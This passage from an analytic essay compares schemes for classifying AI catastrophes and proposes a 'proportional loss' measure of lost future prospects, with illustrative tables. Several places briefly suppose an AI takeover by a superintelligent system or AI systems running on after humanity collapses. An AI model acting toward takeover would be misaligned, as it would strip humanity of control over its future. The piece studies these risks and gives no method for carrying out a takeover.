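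Turchin and Denkenberger sort AI catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and by whose action causes the disaster, such as a careless programmer, a terrorist or the AI itself. Knowing the AI's power gives a rough idea of how much time there is to prepare, and knowing the cause helps identify whom to watch. This is useful for prevention but not for judging the aftermath, because they count both extinction and the end of civilization as catastrophes. A disaster that kills everyone can therefore fall in the same category as one that leaves 8 million people alive.

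In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) classifies AI catastrophes by how they unfold. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative one builds up through smaller harms until society is so fragile that a modest shock brings it down. In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, three problems make one another harder to solve: automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, false information has made public debate almost impossible, and networks of hacked household devices attack power grids.

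How a collapse began may affect recovery. A sudden pandemic could leave libraries, machines and working habits intact, whereas decades of decay might first destroy the trust and skills that survivors would need. But Kasirzadeh's definitions cover only catastrophes that end in extinction or an unrecoverable decline, so they can't be used to determine whether a given collapse would be temporary.

| Scheme | What separates the classes | A collapse with a 90% chance of recovery |
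|---|---|---|
| Ord | Humanity's final condition | Not included |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | The AI's power and who causes the disaster | Grouped with extinction |
| Kasirzadeh | Sudden or gradual onset | Included only if recovery fails |
| Kulveit and colleagues | How much influence and wealth people keep | Not included unless AI systems keep running |

*AI Survival Stories* (2025) starts from an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that they will then destroy humanity, and classifies the ways humanity could survive instead. Humanity would presumably count as having survived even if it farmed without industry for a million years.

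*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews several schemes and finds their categories "fairly subjective". One scheme, for example, has classes for malicious use, the AI race, failures within organizations and rogue AI. These classes overlap, since a company in a race might neglect safety and so release a rogue system. Any of the four causes could lead to extinction, a temporary collapse or a lock-in.

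### Present state, final outcome or lost chances

One way to classify a catastrophe is by the state of the world just afterwards. This rule is the easiest to apply, because an observer only has to count the survivors and see which machines still work. But a bloodless seizure of world power would count as mild, even if the new regime could never be removed. A war that killed 999 in every 1,000 people would count as close to extinction, even if the survivors were certain to rebuild.

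Another rule classifies catastrophes by their eventual outcome. Greaves considers a definition of this kind, under which an existential catastrophe is an event that actually causes the loss of a large part of the future's value. Under this rule, nobody could be sure how to classify a catastrophe when it happened. If a dictator used AI to take over the world, people might think the takeover was permanent, but there would always be some chance that it was not. With the exit rates used earlier, 99 of 100 identical collapses would end in recovery and one in extinction, so the rule would put that one in a different class even though it began like the others.

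Greaves also points out that helping somebody across the road could slightly change who meets whom, and so which children are born. One of those children could become a world dictator a century later. Under the rule, the help would then be an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this odd, but not necessarily a reason to reject the rule.

The remaining rule classifies an event by how much it reduces the chances of a good long-term future. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, define an existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. They imagine a totalitarian regime taking power, with only a slight chance that humanity ever escapes. The takeover is immediately an existential catastrophe under their definition, but its status is unclear under Bostrom's,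 which requires permanent destruction of humanity's potential, because people might still escape. An escape would be a "eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases expected value.

This third rule suits transient states best, because it doesn't require knowing how they will end. Its probabilities should reflect only the damage a collapse would do, not the evidence it would give that our prospects had never been as good as we believed. Greaves suggests a method called imaging, which roughly means asking how things would go if the event happened, rather than what we would infer from learning that it had.

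### Measuring the loss

The lost chances can be expressed as a share of what extinction would cost:

proportional loss = 1 − P(good future after the event)/P(good future without it)

If humanity goes extinct and leaves no successors, the chance of a good future falls to zero, a loss of 100 per cent. If an event changes nothing, the loss is zero. Suppose survivors of a collapse have a 90 per cent chance of recovery, and a recovered civilization has 60 per cent of the original prospects. That leaves 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 per cent, of the original prospects, so the loss is 46 per cent of that from extinction. Most of this loss comes from the worse prospects after recovery, since it would still be 40 per cent if recovery were certain.

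*Fruit picking as an existential risk* uses this comparison and calls the results "units of extinction". Arepo's early estimates are a 52 per cent chance of success now and a 23 per cent chance for a preindustrial society after a collapse. They imply that such a collapse would reduce the chance of success by 56 per cent.

The next table applies the measure to different aftermaths of an AI catastrophe, assuming that humanity would otherwise have a 50 per cent chance of a good future. All the probabilities are invented for illustration.

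| Aftermath | Chance of a good future | Proportional loss |
|---|---|---|
| The AI stops, and the survivors have the prospects in the example above | 27% | 46% |
| AI systems keep running, and their own civilization has a 20% chance of being good | 20% | 60% |
| AI systems keep running, only a human future counts as good, and people have a 2% chance of regaining control | 1% | 98% |
| A regime locks society in place, with a 5% chance of escape | 2.5% | 95% |
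| Extinction without successors | 0% | 100% |

The two rows in which AI systems keep running could describe the same world. The loss rises from 60 per cent in the first to 98 per cent in the second only because the second sets the value of a civilization of AI systems at zero.

A proportional loss doesn't show how good humanity's prospects were to begin with. A 46 per cent loss would reduce a 50 per cent chance of a good future by 23 percentage points, but a 10 per cent chance by only 4.6. Deciding which disaster to prevent requires knowing the fall in percentage points, multiplied by the probability of the disaster.

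The formula also treats every future as either good or worthless. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, reject this division, partly because decisions made in this century could lock in values and institutions that are neither close to the best possible nor worthless. Under the formula, a regime that permanently preserved half of the future's value would count as either no loss or a total loss, depending on whether we called the result good. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the forum version of their argument, suggests that most such lock-ins would leave less than 10 per cent of the value, so the division might still be a fair guide.

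Replacing P in the formula with expected value avoids the problem, because a future with half the value then counts as a 50 per cent loss. Greaves measures the value of humanity's future as the amount that would be lost if humanity immediately but painlessly went extinct, which sets the value of extinction at zero. A lock-in in which most people suffered all their lives could have a value below zero, so its proportional loss would exceed 100 per cent, which is impossible when P is a probability because probabilities are never negative.

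### Guesses, suffering and contested values

All these probabilities are guesses. If the chance of recovery could be anywhere from 50 to 99 per cent, and a recovered civilization could have anywhere from 20 to 100 per cent of the original prospects, the loss ranges from 1 to 90 per cent. That range is too wide to rank disasters precisely, but uncertainty about the prospects after recovery matters more than uncertainty about the chance of recovery. With the other figure held at its value in the example, changing the prospects moves the loss between 10 and 82 per cent, while changing the chance of recovery moves it between 41 and 70 per cent.

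The estimates for recovery and later prospects are also plausibly correlated, since survivors with good soil, books and fuel would find it easier both to rebuild and to succeed afterwards. If the optimistic figures are either both right or both wrong, with equal probability, the average loss is about 46 per cent. Averaging each figure first and then multiplying the averages would instead imply a loss of 55 per cent.

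A more serious objection is that the measure doesn't count suffering. A war that killed nearly 8 billion people would have a proportional loss of zero if recovery were certain and later prospects were unchanged. So would 10,000 years of stagnation in which 20 billion people lived in poverty. These harms would be enormous by any ordinary standard. Because the measure covers only how much of the long-term future is lost, a fair description of a catastrophe must also include the number of deaths, and how people would live afterwards and for how long.

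People also disagree about what a good future is. Someone content with a billion years of decent life on Earth, rather than Arepo's lasting spread to the stars, could use the same formula and find a much smaller loss. Cremer and Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* (2024) that definitions based on lost future value rest on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share. They consider it undemocratic to speak for humanity on that basis. The formula does not remove this problem, but its users can state which futures they count as good, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

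### When the chances shrink but never vanish

If what matters is the chance of a good future, it is hard to say which events are "existential". In *fruit picking as an existential risk*, Arepo concludes that on this view "nothing and everything is an existential risk". Arepo argues that only extinction would strictly be an existential catastrophe in the traditional sense, because survivors always keep some potential for success. But after several collapses, or perhaps even one, their chance of success could be practically zero.

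The simplest answer is to set a threshold. Cotton-Barratt and Ord require the loss of a "large fraction" of expected value but don't give a number, and Greaves suggests counting any event nearly as bad as premature extinction, or worse. If the threshold were a 90 per cent loss, the collapse with a 46 per cent loss would not be existential, but the lock-in with a 5 per cent chance of escape would be.

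A threshold works badly for losses that build up, as they would if four collapses happened in a row and each left 54 per cent of the prospects that existed just before it.

| Collapse | Share of the original prospects left | Total loss so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | 54% | 46% |
| Second | 29% | 71% |
| Third | 16% | 84% |
| Fourth | 9% | 91% |

No single collapse destroys 90 per cent of the remaining prospects, so none is existential by itself, but the four together are. If we judge by the cumulative loss instead, the fourth collapse counts as existential, although it does far less damage than the first.

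Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, uses "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event", not a combination of events that is bad in sum. By that standard, the four collapses would destroy most of humanity's prospects without any existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh's accumulative view, in which many smaller harms can add up to an existential catastrophe, fits such a sequence better.

"Existential" is therefore clearest when it describes the total loss over a whole sequence of events. A single collapse from which people might recover is easier to describe by its own proportional loss, along with the two factors that determine that loss, the chance of recovery and the prospects after recovery.
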